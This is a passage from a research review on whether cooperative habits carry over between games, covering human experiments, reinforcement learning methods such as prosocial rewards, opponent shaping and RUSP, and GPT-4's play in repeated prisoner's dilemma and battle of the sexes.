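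Before the first round of the dilemma, players also guessed their partner's number, and 20 of the 24 guessed 7. So the weak-link game had changed what they expected as well as what they did. However, they might have expected their partner to cooperate, or they might have expected only that their partner would repeat a number. To find out which, Camerer and Knez moved another group from the weak-link game to a dilemma with just three numbers, in which full cooperation meant choosing 3. Half of this group (11 of 22) cooperated fully in the first round, compared with 10 of 24 in a control group playing its second three-number dilemma. The difference was not significant, and Camerer and Knez concluded that cooperation transfers mainly between games that look alike.

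The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The three-number control group came from Caltech and all the other players from the University of Chicago, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The drop from 71 to 50 per cent after the change of numbers could also be due to chance, since a simple test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.15. Camerer and Knez write that they "wouldn't bet heavily" on their conclusion.

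Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, found that similarity between two games isn't enough for behavior to carry over from one to the other. Players chose between X and Y in a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma that differed in only one payoff. In both games, players got 20 each if both chose X and 10 each if both chose Y, and a player who chose X against Y got 0. A player who chose Y against X got 10 or 15 in the stag hunt, and 25 or 30 in the prisoner's dilemma. Each group of ten played several series of one game, several of the other, and then returned to the first. Players were matched with a random, anonymous member of their group in each round, and after each round there was a five in six chance that the series would continue.

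People chose X, the cooperative option, more often in the stag hunt than in the dilemma, whichever game they played first. No group that had settled on X in the stag hunt carried it into the dilemma, though a few groups carried mutual Y from one game to the other. Judged by joint payoff, the players' mistake was failing to transfer cooperation to the dilemma, where they could have sustained it and earned 20 each instead of 10.

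Two differences might explain why the results conflict. Camerer and Knez kept each pair together, so players had reason to expect a partner who had just been reliable to stay reliable. Duffy and Fehr's players met a new partner almost every round. They had also seen both payoff tables in advance, which drew attention to the one number that changed. Camerer and Knez revealed the second game only after the first was over.

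### Repeating an action or carrying over trust

Juvina, Lebiere and colleagues (2012), in *Generalization of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction*, had 60 pairs play 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and 200 rounds of chicken, in one order or the other. The two games differed only in which of two bad outcomes was worse:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Average from taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
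| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 1 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Chicken | 10 | 1 | −10 | −1 | 4.5 |

Players do best jointly by taking turns in this version of chicken and by cooperating steadily in the dilemma. This difference allowed Juvina and colleagues to look for two kinds of transfer. In surface transfer, players repeat an action that worked before. In deep transfer, they carry over something more abstract, such as trust that the partner will return a favour, which may lead them to act differently in the new game. When players move from the dilemma to chicken, surface transfer should produce more mutual yielding, and deep transfer more turn-taking.

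Pairs who had already played the prisoner's dilemma gave way together in chicken more often than pairs who started with chicken, mostly in the early rounds. They also took turns more often and learned to do so faster. Pairs who had played chicken first cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than pairs who started with it, but their turn-taking didn't detectably carry over. *Reciprocal Trust Mediates Deep Transfer of Learning Between Games of Strategic Interaction* (2013) concludes that surface similarity can help or hinder, depending on whether it leads players towards the best solution in the new game.

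The improvement in the dilemma after chicken was the statistically stronger effect, but both kinds of transfer could explain it. Many pairs had sometimes both given way in chicken, so either repeating that action or trusting each other would produce more cooperation in the dilemma. The main evidence for deep transfer is the extra turn-taking in chicken after the dilemma (p = 0.044). Every pair had also played 200 rounds before its second game. Without a group that played the same game twice, or changed partners in between, general experience is hard to rule out as the cause.

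Juvina and colleagues favour trust as the explanation. After each game, players rated how far they and their partner trusted each other and how fairly each had behaved. Pairs with higher ratings after the first game tended to cooperate more in the second, with a correlation of 0.47 when the second game was the prisoner's dilemma and 0.28 when it was chicken. But a pair that happens to coordinate well will tend to report trust and also cooperate later, even if trust has no effect on cooperation.

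Juvina and colleagues also built a computer model of a player. A version that learned only from payoffs and the partner's past moves reproduced surface transfer but not deep transfer, so they added a running trust score that rises when the partner takes a cooperative risk and falls when the partner competes. The simulated player first maximises its lead over the partner. After enough mutually destructive rounds, it switches to maximising the partner's payoff to rebuild trust, and once the trust score is high enough, it maximises their combined payoff. The model's choices correlated at 0.89 with those of the human players. The researchers tuned the model by hand to the same data, so the fit shows that such a mechanism could produce the results, but not that people use it.

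If people do work this way, the weight they put on another player's payoff depends on trust rather than being a fixed trait. In this model it starts at −1, because a player maximising a lead counts the partner's gains as losses, and it reaches 1 once trust is established. A tester who measured the weight with a trusted partner could not assume it would be the same with a stranger.

### Learning to cooperate or learning to do well together

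Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether people who have learned to cooperate in a dilemma then look for the best joint outcome in an "alternation game". This game has the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 98, R = 49, P = 43, S = 42), but players who take turns defecting average 70 each, while players who both cooperate every round get 49. If people had learned only to pick the cooperative action, a history of cooperation should make them less likely to take turns.

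Sixteen students played ten series of a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is easy to sustain, then four series of the alternation game. Chang reports that they played the alternation game more efficiently than 16 students who had not played the dilemma first. This supports the idea that the first group had learned to look for a good joint outcome.

Chang also had students move between the easy dilemma and a hard one, in which the reward for mutual cooperation fell from 48 to 32. In the easy version, a player does well to start cooperating if there is at least a 16 per cent chance that the other will cooperate until betrayed, compared with 81 per cent in the hard version. Students who began with the easy dilemma cooperated more in the hard one, and the effect lasted. Starting with the hard dilemma did not lastingly reduce cooperation in the easy one. Chang gives no rates for these results,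 and each sequence had only 16 players, so they are suggestive at best.

Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, found signs of the cruder habit. Each person played two games at once for at least 200 rounds, with a different partner in each game. The games came from a set of four. One was an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Two were alternation games, in which steady cooperation earned 7 a round and taking turns earned more, an average of 9 in the strong version and 7.5 in the weak one. In the fourth, the self-interest game, the selfish action was best for both players.

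In the weak alternation game, pairs cooperated in 31 per cent of rounds when the players' other game was the prisoner's dilemma, and in 11 per cent when it was the strong alternation game. This habit of cooperating lost them only half a point per round compared with taking turns, whereas steady cooperation loses 2 points per round in the strong alternation game. In the second hundred rounds of the strong alternation game, both players cooperated in 13 per cent of rounds when their other game was the dilemma, and in 1 per cent when it was the self-interest game.

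Selfishness may carry over in the same way. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma was 46 per cent when the other game was the self-interest game and 23 per cent when it was strong alternation, though the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.10). Players had a different partner in each game, so none of this can come from trust in a particular person.

Playing two games at once is also harder than playing one. In the strong alternation game, turn-taking fell from 71 per cent when people played only that game to 45 per cent when they also played a second. To separate the added difficulty from habits spreading between games, Bednar and colleagues compared different pairings and found that the kind of mistake people made depended on the other game. They suggest that habits spread from games in which play settles into one predictable outcome to games in which it varies more. Juvina and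 colleagues question this rule because they found transfer in both directions, although their participants played the games one after the other.

Cooperative experience may even help in a competitive game. Bednar and colleagues describe an experiment by Savikhin and Sheremeta in which people played a public goods game and a lottery contest at the same time. People tend to bid too much in such contests, but those who were also cooperating in the public goods game overbid less, and their contributions to the public good did not fall. In a different experiment, Cason and Gangadharan found that people cooperated less on a public good when they were also competing in a market.

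### Knowledge of the game and knowledge of the player

When the same two people play both games, each can carry over knowledge of what works in such games and knowledge of the other person. Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Game-Specific and Player-Specific Knowledge Combine to Drive Transfer of Learning*, call these game-specific and player-specific knowledge. To separate them, they designed an experiment in which people play the prisoner's dilemma and chicken against a computerised partner that either stays the same or changes between games. Any transfer that remains when the partner changes can't come from player-specific knowledge. Their trust model predicted transfer in both conditions, and more of it when the partner stayed the same.

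A stronger test replaces both the partner and the game. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, had 96 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas under one of two sets of rules. In the cooperative setting, T was 5 and each round had a seven in eight chance of leading to another. In the uncooperative setting, T was 6 and the chance was one in eight, which is too low for even the threat of permanent retaliation to make cooperation worthwhile. The settings shared the other payoffs (R = 4, P = 1, S = 0). As intended, most people in the cooperative setting learned to cooperate and most in the uncooperative setting learned to defect.

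Everyone then made single decisions in several new games. In the dictator game, one person divides 100 units with a recipient who has no say. People from the cooperative setting gave away 22.7 per cent on average, and people from the uncooperative setting gave 9.5 per cent. In an online version with 237 people, the figures were 27.4 and 16.5 per cent. The recipients in that version had not taken part in the first stage, so neither trust in a familiar partner nor hope of a favour in return can explain the result.

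A concern for the total payoff doesn't explain the giving either. Every division of the 100 units has the same total, so a player who wants to maximise the total has no reason to give anything, and one who gives the recipient's payoff less weight than their own should keep everything. The disposition that carried over therefore looks more like a habit of sharing, or a norm about how people ought to behave. In a second experiment, people from the cooperative setting were also more willing to pay to punish somebody who had been selfish towards a third person, which fits a norm.

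Peysakhovich and Rand think the norm works mainly through intuition. They gave people three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. The setting clearly affected the later generosity of people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but did not significantly affect that of people who got all three right. Their main experiments had no group that skipped the repeated games, so it is unclear whether cooperation made people more generous or defection made them less so.

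Feedback is a likely reason why a habit carried over to complete strangers in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment but did not survive a change of one payoff in Duffy and Fehr's. Peysakhovich and Rand's players made their later decisions without seeing any results, while Duffy and Fehr's players soon found out whether others were still cooperating. Cooperation also faded in Camerer and Knez's dilemma, as did mutual yielding in Juvina and colleagues' chicken game, which suggests that people correct a misplaced habit once it starts to lower their payoffs.

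People can also carry over a way of reasoning about opponents. *Learning and Transfer in Signaling Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2004) studied a contest between an established firm and a possible rival. The rival sees how much the firm produces but not whether its costs are high or low, and profits from entering the market only if they are high. A low-cost firm can keep the rival out by producing more than a high-cost firm could afford to.

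In their first experiment, Cooper and Kagel switched people to a mathematically identical game with prices instead of quantities and a rescaled, rearranged payoff table. Before the switch, the share of low-cost firms using the strategy had been rising by 4.6 percentage points each time people played that role. It fell by 3.1 points the first time they played it after the switch, then began to rise again. These players did much better than beginners but never caught up with people who had not switched.

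Cooper and Kagel's second experiment changed the rival's payoffs. At first, high-cost firms could keep the rival out by imitating low-cost ones. After the change, a rival who could not tell the two apart would enter, so low-cost firms had to set themselves apart by producing more. Players who had moved from the first game did this far more often than beginners, and about as often as people already experienced in the new game. Neither repeating an old action nor expecting the rival to behave as before would have worked. Cooper and Kagel conclude that some players had learned to predict a rival's choices from the rival's payoffs. Psychologists have usually found that people transfer what they learn only between tasks that seem very similar, so these players did better than that research would suggest.

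### The game people think they are playing

A person who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may do so because they believe the game is a stag hunt, rather than out of a cooperative habit. Halevy, Chou and Murnighan studied how people picture conflicts by asking them to express a conflict as a table of payoffs. At least 70 per cent of people used just four of the hundreds of possible games, Halevy said in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). The four were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt and "maximizing difference", in which cooperating is always better for both players and the only reason to defect is to come out ahead of the other.

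Steinmann (2026), in *Constructing Conflict Templates*, repeated the exercise with 268 people and got a weaker result. Each person made up a conflict between two people with two options each and rated the four possible outcomes for both sides. Only 12.7 per cent of these conflicts exactly matched the payoff order of one of the four games, though random answers would have matched less than 1 per cent of the time. Allowing ties and comparing only which choices were best raised the share to 50.7 per cent.

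By that looser count, people described 87 stag hunts and only 10 prisoner's dilemmas. People who filled in a payoff table described more competitive conflicts than people who ranked outcomes in words. Participants invented these conflicts themselves, so the results don't show how often people misread a payoff table that an experimenter gives them, but they are a reason to check. If somebody treats a prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt, cooperating can be the best reply in the game they have in mind, and explaining the payoffs may change their behaviour without changing their disposition.

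### From people to artificial agents

These experiments show that people can carry over actions, expectations about a partner, norms of sharing and ways of reasoning. Researchers can test for each of these in artificial agents, but can't infer from the experiments which to expect, partly because people come to the laboratory with a lifetime of social experience. Peysakhovich and Rand argue that people who cooperate with strangers do so partly because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and about 50 rounds of a game can only adjust habits that already exist. A program that learns only from its own play has no such habits, while a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing.

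People also keep learning during the second game, which is probably why many of their mistakes fade. An artificial agent whose training has ended may be unable to correct itself this way unless it can use the record of earlier rounds, so it could keep making a mistake that people would drop after a few rounds. But an agent that works out its best choice from the payoffs each time might never make the mistake.

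Trust depends on remembering a partner and believing that the partner is still the same. An agent may start each game with no memory of the last one, or play against a copy of itself. Where people cooperate in the next game because they trust their partner, an agent without that memory would have to build that trust again, even if it had learned the same lesson about the game.

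## Reinforcement learning agents trained to cooperate

A researcher can control everything a learning program experiences, then stop its learning and test it on a game it has never played. Spiliopoulos (2015) did this in *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games* using neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections.

### Networks trained on one kind of game

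Each network took in the eight payoffs of a two-player, two-action game and produced a probability for each of its own actions. After every game, an update made the network more likely to choose the best reply to what its opponent had just done. A population of ten networks played 70,000 games. The opponent and the payoffs changed every time, but all the games came from one class. Spiliopoulos then switched off learning and tested the population on 1,000 games from each class.

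The seven classes were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken, battle of the sexes, zero-sum games, discoordination games (one player wants to match and the other wants to differ) and "no competition" games (the same outcome is best for both players). An eighth population trained on a mixture of all seven.

Payoffs ranged from −1 to 1. On a mixed set of test games, the networks trained on stag hunts averaged 0.324, the highest of any population, and those trained on the prisoner's dilemma averaged −0.179, the lowest. Training on dilemmas, zero-sum games or discoordination games was poor preparation, since for each of them some other kind of training led to higher payoffs in all seven classes of games.

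The damage from dilemma training is clearest in the two classes of games that always have exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The table shows how often both networks played that equilibrium.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma (both defect) | No competition (both get their best outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| No competition | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| All seven classes | 90.1% | 84.4% |

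The dilemma-trained networks reached the best outcome of a no-competition game 0.4 per cent of the time, whereas two networks choosing at random would reach it about a quarter of the time. They were systematically avoiding an outcome that was best for both of them, which selfishness can't explain. Spiliopoulos suggests that training on one class of games teaches a simple rule that happens to give the right answer there. One rule that would fit these numbers is to pick whichever action leaves the other player worse off. In a dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains a player 1 or 2 points and costs the other player 3 or 4, so the harm to the other player is the easier signal to learn from. The same rule works perfectly in zero-sum games, and the networks trained on those games did behave much like the dilemma-trained ones. When both players want the same outcome, the rule leaves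 both worse off.

Training on discoordination games did harm in a different way. These games have no consistent best reply to learn, and after training on them, two networks from the same population chose the same action only half the time.

The stag hunt networks earned the most of any population in the prisoner's dilemma, but only because each population played against itself, so their partners cooperated too. Cooperating was not their best reply, and a defector could have exploited them. The networks trained on all seven classes adapted much better to each game, which meant that they defected in dilemmas. When they reached an equilibrium in a stag hunt, it was the safe one 73 per cent of the time. Spiliopoulos concludes that cruder transfer often led to better outcomes. This is true of joint payoffs, but the networks with varied training came closer to playing each game correctly for themselves.

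Spiliopoulos also changed the payoffs in small steps, turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, then a no-competition game, then chicken, and then back into a prisoner's dilemma. Most networks trained on a single class of game hardly changed their behaviour. Those trained on all the classes changed gradually rather than at the point where one game became another.

These networks met a new opponent in every game and had no memory of earlier play, so they could not learn reciprocity and learned only to defect in the dilemma. Researchers have to get selfish learners to cooperate in a dilemma before they can test whether that cooperation transfers to other games.

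### Rewarding an agent for its partner's success

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn more reward. The simplest way to make such an agent cooperate is to change the reward. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained agents with a reward of (1 − α) times their own payoff plus α times their partner's. Setting α to 0.5 weights both payoffs equally, which trains the agent to maximise their sum.

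In their basic stag hunt, the reward is 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging whatever the partner does, and a lower amount, g, for hunting alone. If g is −2, a selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks the chance of its partner hunting is above three quarters. For a prosocial agent with α = 0.5, the threshold is three eighths. The prosocial threshold is half the selfish one for any value of g, so it is always below one half. The prosocial agent should therefore hunt even if its partner is still choosing at random. Once the prosocial agent hunts reliably, a selfish partner does best by learning to hunt as well.

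This is why changing one agent can be enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting stag, and that above some level of α, nearly all starting beliefs lead to that outcome. That level can be high. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, hunting stag with a partner who always hunts hare becomes worthwhile only when α exceeds two thirds, which means caring about the partner more than twice as much as oneself. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid values above 0.5, because such an agent may lower its own payoff without raising the total.

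In simulations of the basic game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. The benefit was less reliable in larger groups. When five agents formed a star, with four playing only against the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial made it much more likely that everyone would hunt. When all five played each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a five-player weak-link game, where the lowest effort determines what everybody gets, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. Camerer and Knez's students all reached the highest effort by the second round of a similar game, but they played in pairs.

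Peysakhovich and Lerer also built stag hunts in which agents move around a grid. In one, picking a young plant earns 1 point for the picker, while waiting until it matures earns 2 for both agents. Making one of the two agents prosocial helped, because a partner moving at random often comes across mature plants and learns that waiting earns more. In another, a stag chases the nearest agent, and both agents must step on it together to earn 5 points each. The agent being chased tends to touch the stag alone, lose points and learn to stay away, so even a prosocial agent may never discover the reward for hunting together. Making one agent prosocial therefore made little difference, though making both prosocial worked better.

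The result also depends on the fact that in the stag hunt, unlike in other games, a selfish partner's best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. The table shows what should happen when an agent with α = 0.5 and a selfish agent learn together in each of the five games. It uses the payoffs from earlier and assumes that neither agent can respond to past moves.

| Game | Prosocial learner | Selfish learner | Payoffs (prosocial, selfish) | Two selfish learners |
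|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | Usually hunts stag | Usually hunts stag | Usually 4, 4 | 4, 4 or 2, 2 |
| Chicken | Gives way | Goes straight | 1, 4 | 1, 4 or 4, 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | Goes where the partner goes | Usually goes to own favourite | Usually 2, 3 | 2, 3 or 3, 2 |
| Matching pennies | Has no reason to change | Exploits any bias | Below 0, above 0 | 0, 0 on average |

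In the stag hunt, the prosocial agent's owner gains even if they care only about that agent's payoff, but in the prisoner's dilemma they would have been better off with a selfish agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer make the same point about dilemmas, and add that a selfish agent also does better in a stag hunt if the partner can't adapt.

An agent trained to maximise the sum of both players' payoffs learns nothing from matching pennies, because the sum is the same whatever it plays. If it happens to start by showing heads 60 per cent of the time, training will not correct this, and a selfish opponent can learn to win 0.2 points a round from it.

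### Shaping how the other player learns

Another approach, opponent shaping, keeps the agent selfish but lets it take into account that its opponent is also learning. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced its best-known form, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour in whatever direction would raise its reward if the opponent stayed the same. A LOLA agent predicts the opponent's next learning step and asks how its own behaviour would alter that step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how each player behaves, and V₁ and V₂ the rewards each can expect. In the form that *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) uses, player 1 changes θ₁ at each step by

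δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure how a quantity responds to small changes in θ₁ and θ₂, δ is the size of the agent's own learning step, and η is the size it assumes for the opponent's. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₂V₁ shows which changes in the opponent would help player 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ shows how player 1 can alter the direction of the opponent's learning. Their product gives the change in player 1's behaviour that would steer the opponent towards helping player 1.

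In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent learns to defect if player 1 always cooperates, because defecting raises the opponent's reward. If player 1 cooperates only after the opponent has cooperated, then cooperating can raise the opponent's reward. The second term pushes player 1 towards this conditional behaviour, although player 1's objective doesn't include the opponent's reward.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, each agent learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, while two ordinary learners ended up defecting. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents settled on the equilibrium of showing heads half the time, while ordinary learners never settled. The same method therefore produced cooperation in a dilemma without making agents exploitable in a zero-sum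 game.

However, these agents learned each game from scratch, so the learning method carried over between games but the behaviour it produced did not. If the tit-for-tat agent trained on the prisoner's dilemma played chicken without further learning, it would collide with an opponent committed to driving straight, as would any other agent that copies its opponent.

### Where both players must give way

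Even the learning method can fail when each player would like the other to make the concession. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed this with a game about two people who share a tandem but face in opposite directions. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, and negative numbers mean pedalling backwards. Each tries to minimise a loss:

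- the first rider's loss is (x + y)² − 2x
- the second rider's loss is (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term raises the riders' losses when they work against each other, but each also finds it easier to pedal forwards. Ordinary learners can settle wherever x + y = 1, where their losses add up to 0. A LOLA rider pushes harder because it expects the other to ease off in response. When both riders do this, neither eases off enough. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9 per rider. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

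Their fix, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), combines LOLA with LookAhead, a method in which an agent predicts its opponent's next step but treats that step as something it can't influence. LookAhead is safe in the tandem game but mostly leads to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. At each learning step, SOS adjusts how much of LOLA's steering term to add. It reduces the term when the term would point the agent too strongly against LookAhead's direction, and also when the agents are close to a point where ordinary learning would stop. SOS agents learned tit-for-tat in the dilemma about as well as LOLA agents, and their losses in the tandem game averaged 0.

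Chicken was harder. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which the players get 0 each if both swerve and −100 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. It compared several learning methods at high "look-ahead rates", meaning that each agent assumed its opponent would take large learning steps.

| Method | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
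|---|---|---|
| LOLA, approximate version | Tit-for-tat | Crash |
| SOS | Tit-for-tat | Crash |
| LOLA, exact version | Tit-for-tat | Swerve |
| COLA | Noisier form of tit-for-tat | Swerve |
| Higher-order LOLA | Fails to settle | Swerve |
| Competitive gradient descent | Defect | Swerve |

A method that finds cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can fail badly in chicken, where both players must give way to cooperate, though it need not. Competitive gradient descent, which does not try to shape the opponent, fails in the dilemma but succeeds in chicken, so success in one game is weak evidence of success in the other.

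The two versions of LOLA differ only in how they estimate the effect of the opponent's next step. The exact version calculates the agent's reward after the step, while the approximate version extends the current rate of change in a straight line. A rough calculation suggests why this matters so much in chicken. Suppose both drivers go straight half the time, so each averages −25. If the other driver always swerved, the first would average 0.5, so no retreat by the other driver could be worth more than 25.5 points. With a look-ahead rate of 1, the straight-line estimate of the expected retreat's value is about 156 points. This makes going straight look far more effective than it could be, and both drivers take a huge step towards it.

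Smaller steps would avoid this error, and Letcher and colleagues' guarantees for SOS hold only when the steps are small enough. But at low look-ahead rates, every method that Willi and colleagues tested in the repeated dilemma learned to defect. The higher rates that lead approximate LOLA and SOS to cooperate in that game also lead them to crash in the other.

The swerving agents had not found a perfect solution either. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because each agent could have gained a point by going straight while the other swerved. Its total payoff is 0, the same as when only one driver gives way. The successful methods' achievement was avoiding the loss of 100.

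Researchers had suspected that LOLA agents are arrogant because each assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner, even when the opponent is another LOLA agent. COLA removes this false assumption by training the two learning rules until each correctly predicts the other. In the tandem game, both agents still pushed too hard and failed to settle at the good outcomes, so Willi and colleagues concluded that the false assumption was not the cause of the arrogance.

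Later methods changed other parts of LOLA. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) modified how it takes learning steps, and *LOQA* (2024) models the opponent as a Q-learner, the kind of program that Littman and Stone used. How much an agent must know about its opponent is still a practical limit. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) assumes full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and learning steps, which a stranger is unlikely to provide. The original LOLA work included a version that instead estimates the opponent's behaviour from its moves.

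### Training agents to find out whom they are dealing with

A third approach varies what agents want during training and hides it from them. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, argues that agents which have met only cooperators may behave unpredictably when somebody defects. Baker's method, RUSP, therefore exposes agents to partners with many different degrees of concern for others. Each training episode begins with these steps:

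1. The program divides the agents into groups at random. Some groups may contain just one agent.
2. It fills in a table of weights, with a row for each agent. Each weight within a group is a random number between 0 and 1, and weights between groups are 0.
3. It rescales each row to add up to 1. An agent's training reward is the sum of everyone's payoffs, multiplied by the weights in its row.
4. It gives each agent a blurred copy of the table by adding random noise to every weight. The amount of noise differs between agents and between weights, and each agent knows how noisy its own copy is.

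Suppose two agents are in the same group, and the random numbers in the first agent's row are 0.3 for itself and 0.2 for its partner. After rescaling, these become 0.6 and 0.4. Baker's prisoner's dilemma has T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2 to this agent, and defecting is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6, so it should cooperate. It should also cooperate with a defector.

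In this game, an agent does better in a single round by cooperating if it gives its partner's payoff more than half the weight it gives its own. With two agents, that happens in three episodes out of eight on average, and defecting is better in the rest. An agent that can't see the table clearly has to watch what its partner does to learn which kind of partner it has. Baker hypothesized that this would teach agents to reciprocate.

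After training, Baker tested the agents with the original selfish payoffs and no noise. Agents trained without RUSP always defected. RUSP agents cooperated with each other, and defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. When all agents saw the same noisy table during training, they learned to defect. When each saw a different but equally noisy copy, they cooperated but often let a constant defector exploit them. Reciprocity never emerged when agents in a group shared rewards almost equally and saw the table without noise. Reciprocity was more stable when agents sometimes trained against older versions of themselves.

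The method also worked in several other settings, though less completely in some:

- **Reputation.** Three agents took turns playing the dilemma in pairs while the third watched. RUSP agents were more likely to defect against a player they had seen defecting, even if they had never played against it themselves.
- **Prisoner's Buddy.** Five agents each chose a partner or sat out. Two agents who chose each other got 2 points each, while an agent whose choice went unreturned lost 2. Selfish agents formed no pairs, but RUSP agents formed pairs that usually lasted.
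- **Oasis.** Three simulated bodies competed for enough food to keep two alive. In some RUSP groups, two agents kept the third away from the food, and up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode fell on that one agent.
- **Cleanup and Harvest.** Agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, or avoid picking apples faster than they could grow back. RUSP raised the group's total reward, but hiding the weights made no difference.

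Oasis shows that cooperating with one player can mean being hostile to another. RUSP raised the average reward there, and therefore the joint payoff, but an agent that had learned to pair up against an outsider could be harmful in a setting with enough food for everyone.

Baker trained the agents separately in each environment, so these results show transfer from altered rewards to the original ones within the same game. They don't show that an agent trained in the prisoner's dilemma would play chicken well, and there is reason to doubt it, because altering the rewards in Baker's dilemma never produces chicken. Greed and fear are equal in Baker's payoffs, so the same weight overcomes both, and each agent's altered game is either still a prisoner's dilemma or one in which cooperating is always better. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, by contrast, a moderate concern for the other player turns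 the dilemma into chicken, as described earlier. Applying random weights to a wider range of payoffs would give agents experience of more kinds of game, much like the mixed training that helped Spiliopoulos's networks.

### Strangers and changing games

An agent may also have to play with a partner whose training was nothing like its own. Du, Leibo and colleagues write in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) that such an agent must be able to reciprocate with like-minded partners while resisting exploitation by others. A common approach is to train a separate strategy for each of several types of partner, then have the agent use a stranger's early moves to decide which type it has met. Researchers first used a version of this idea in zero-sum games, then extended it to mixed-motive games in the work on Melting Pot.

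The repeated chicken test in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which pairs an agent with a stranger, is especially hard for agents trained to maximise a shared reward. If the total reward is highest when both players yield, such agents learn to yield, and their training doesn't reward them for going straight when they notice that a stranger always yields. An agent that sorts partners into types could recognise such a stranger, but only if it had trained with a partner of that type. Sorting partners also doesn't show an agent that the game itself has changed.

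More recent work has made prosocial rewards easier to use outside a simulation, where an agent can't normally see how rewarding an outcome is for others. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward, then apply that prediction to what it saw happening to others. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in Clean Up, in Commons Harvest and in a game where some must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can escape. In the lever game and Clean Up, the best agents matched those that could see everyone's true rewards. The most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, so the high joint payoff again didn't show who was making the sacrifice.

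This method works best when all the agents have the same preferences. In battle of the sexes, an agent that assumed its partner's payoffs matched its own would value a meeting at its own favourite concert at 3 for each of them, and a meeting at its partner's favourite at 2 for each. It would calculate totals of 6 and 4, although the true total is 5 in both cases. Two such agents could fail to meet because each would go to its own favourite, having calculated that meeting there was best for both.

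*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) studies agents whose payoffs change during play, so that one game turns into another. Each agent continually estimates how likely every other player is to cooperate and uses these estimates to plan. Such an agent can carry what it has learned about a partner into a new game without carrying over an action. For example, if it estimates that its partner will cooperate nine times in ten and cares only about its own payoff in the next round, then with the payoffs used earlier it should hunt stag in the stag hunt, go straight in chicken and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The estimate might need to change too, since a partner who cooperated in a stag hunt may have good reason to stop when the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

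## Language models tested across many games

Developers train language models on so much text that researchers usually can't tell which games a model has already encountered in training. This makes it hard to test for transfer in the strict sense, which requires knowing the game in which a habit was learned. Researchers can still test whether models that cooperate in a dilemma behave in a related way in other games, as they should if they have a general cooperative disposition.

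### GPT-4 in two games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play 144 kinds of two-player, two-action game for ten rounds each. They then examined the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes more closely.

In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but when its partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This was correct for maximizing its own score, since it got 10 points a round instead of 8, but a mistake for maximizing the joint score, which was 10 a round instead of 16. GPT-4 resumed cooperating when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

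In battle of the sexes, each player got 10 for meeting at their own favourite place and 7 for meeting at the other's. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two places, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so they met in half the rounds and GPT-4 averaged 5. It would have averaged 8.5 if it had followed its partner, so it did badly by both standards.

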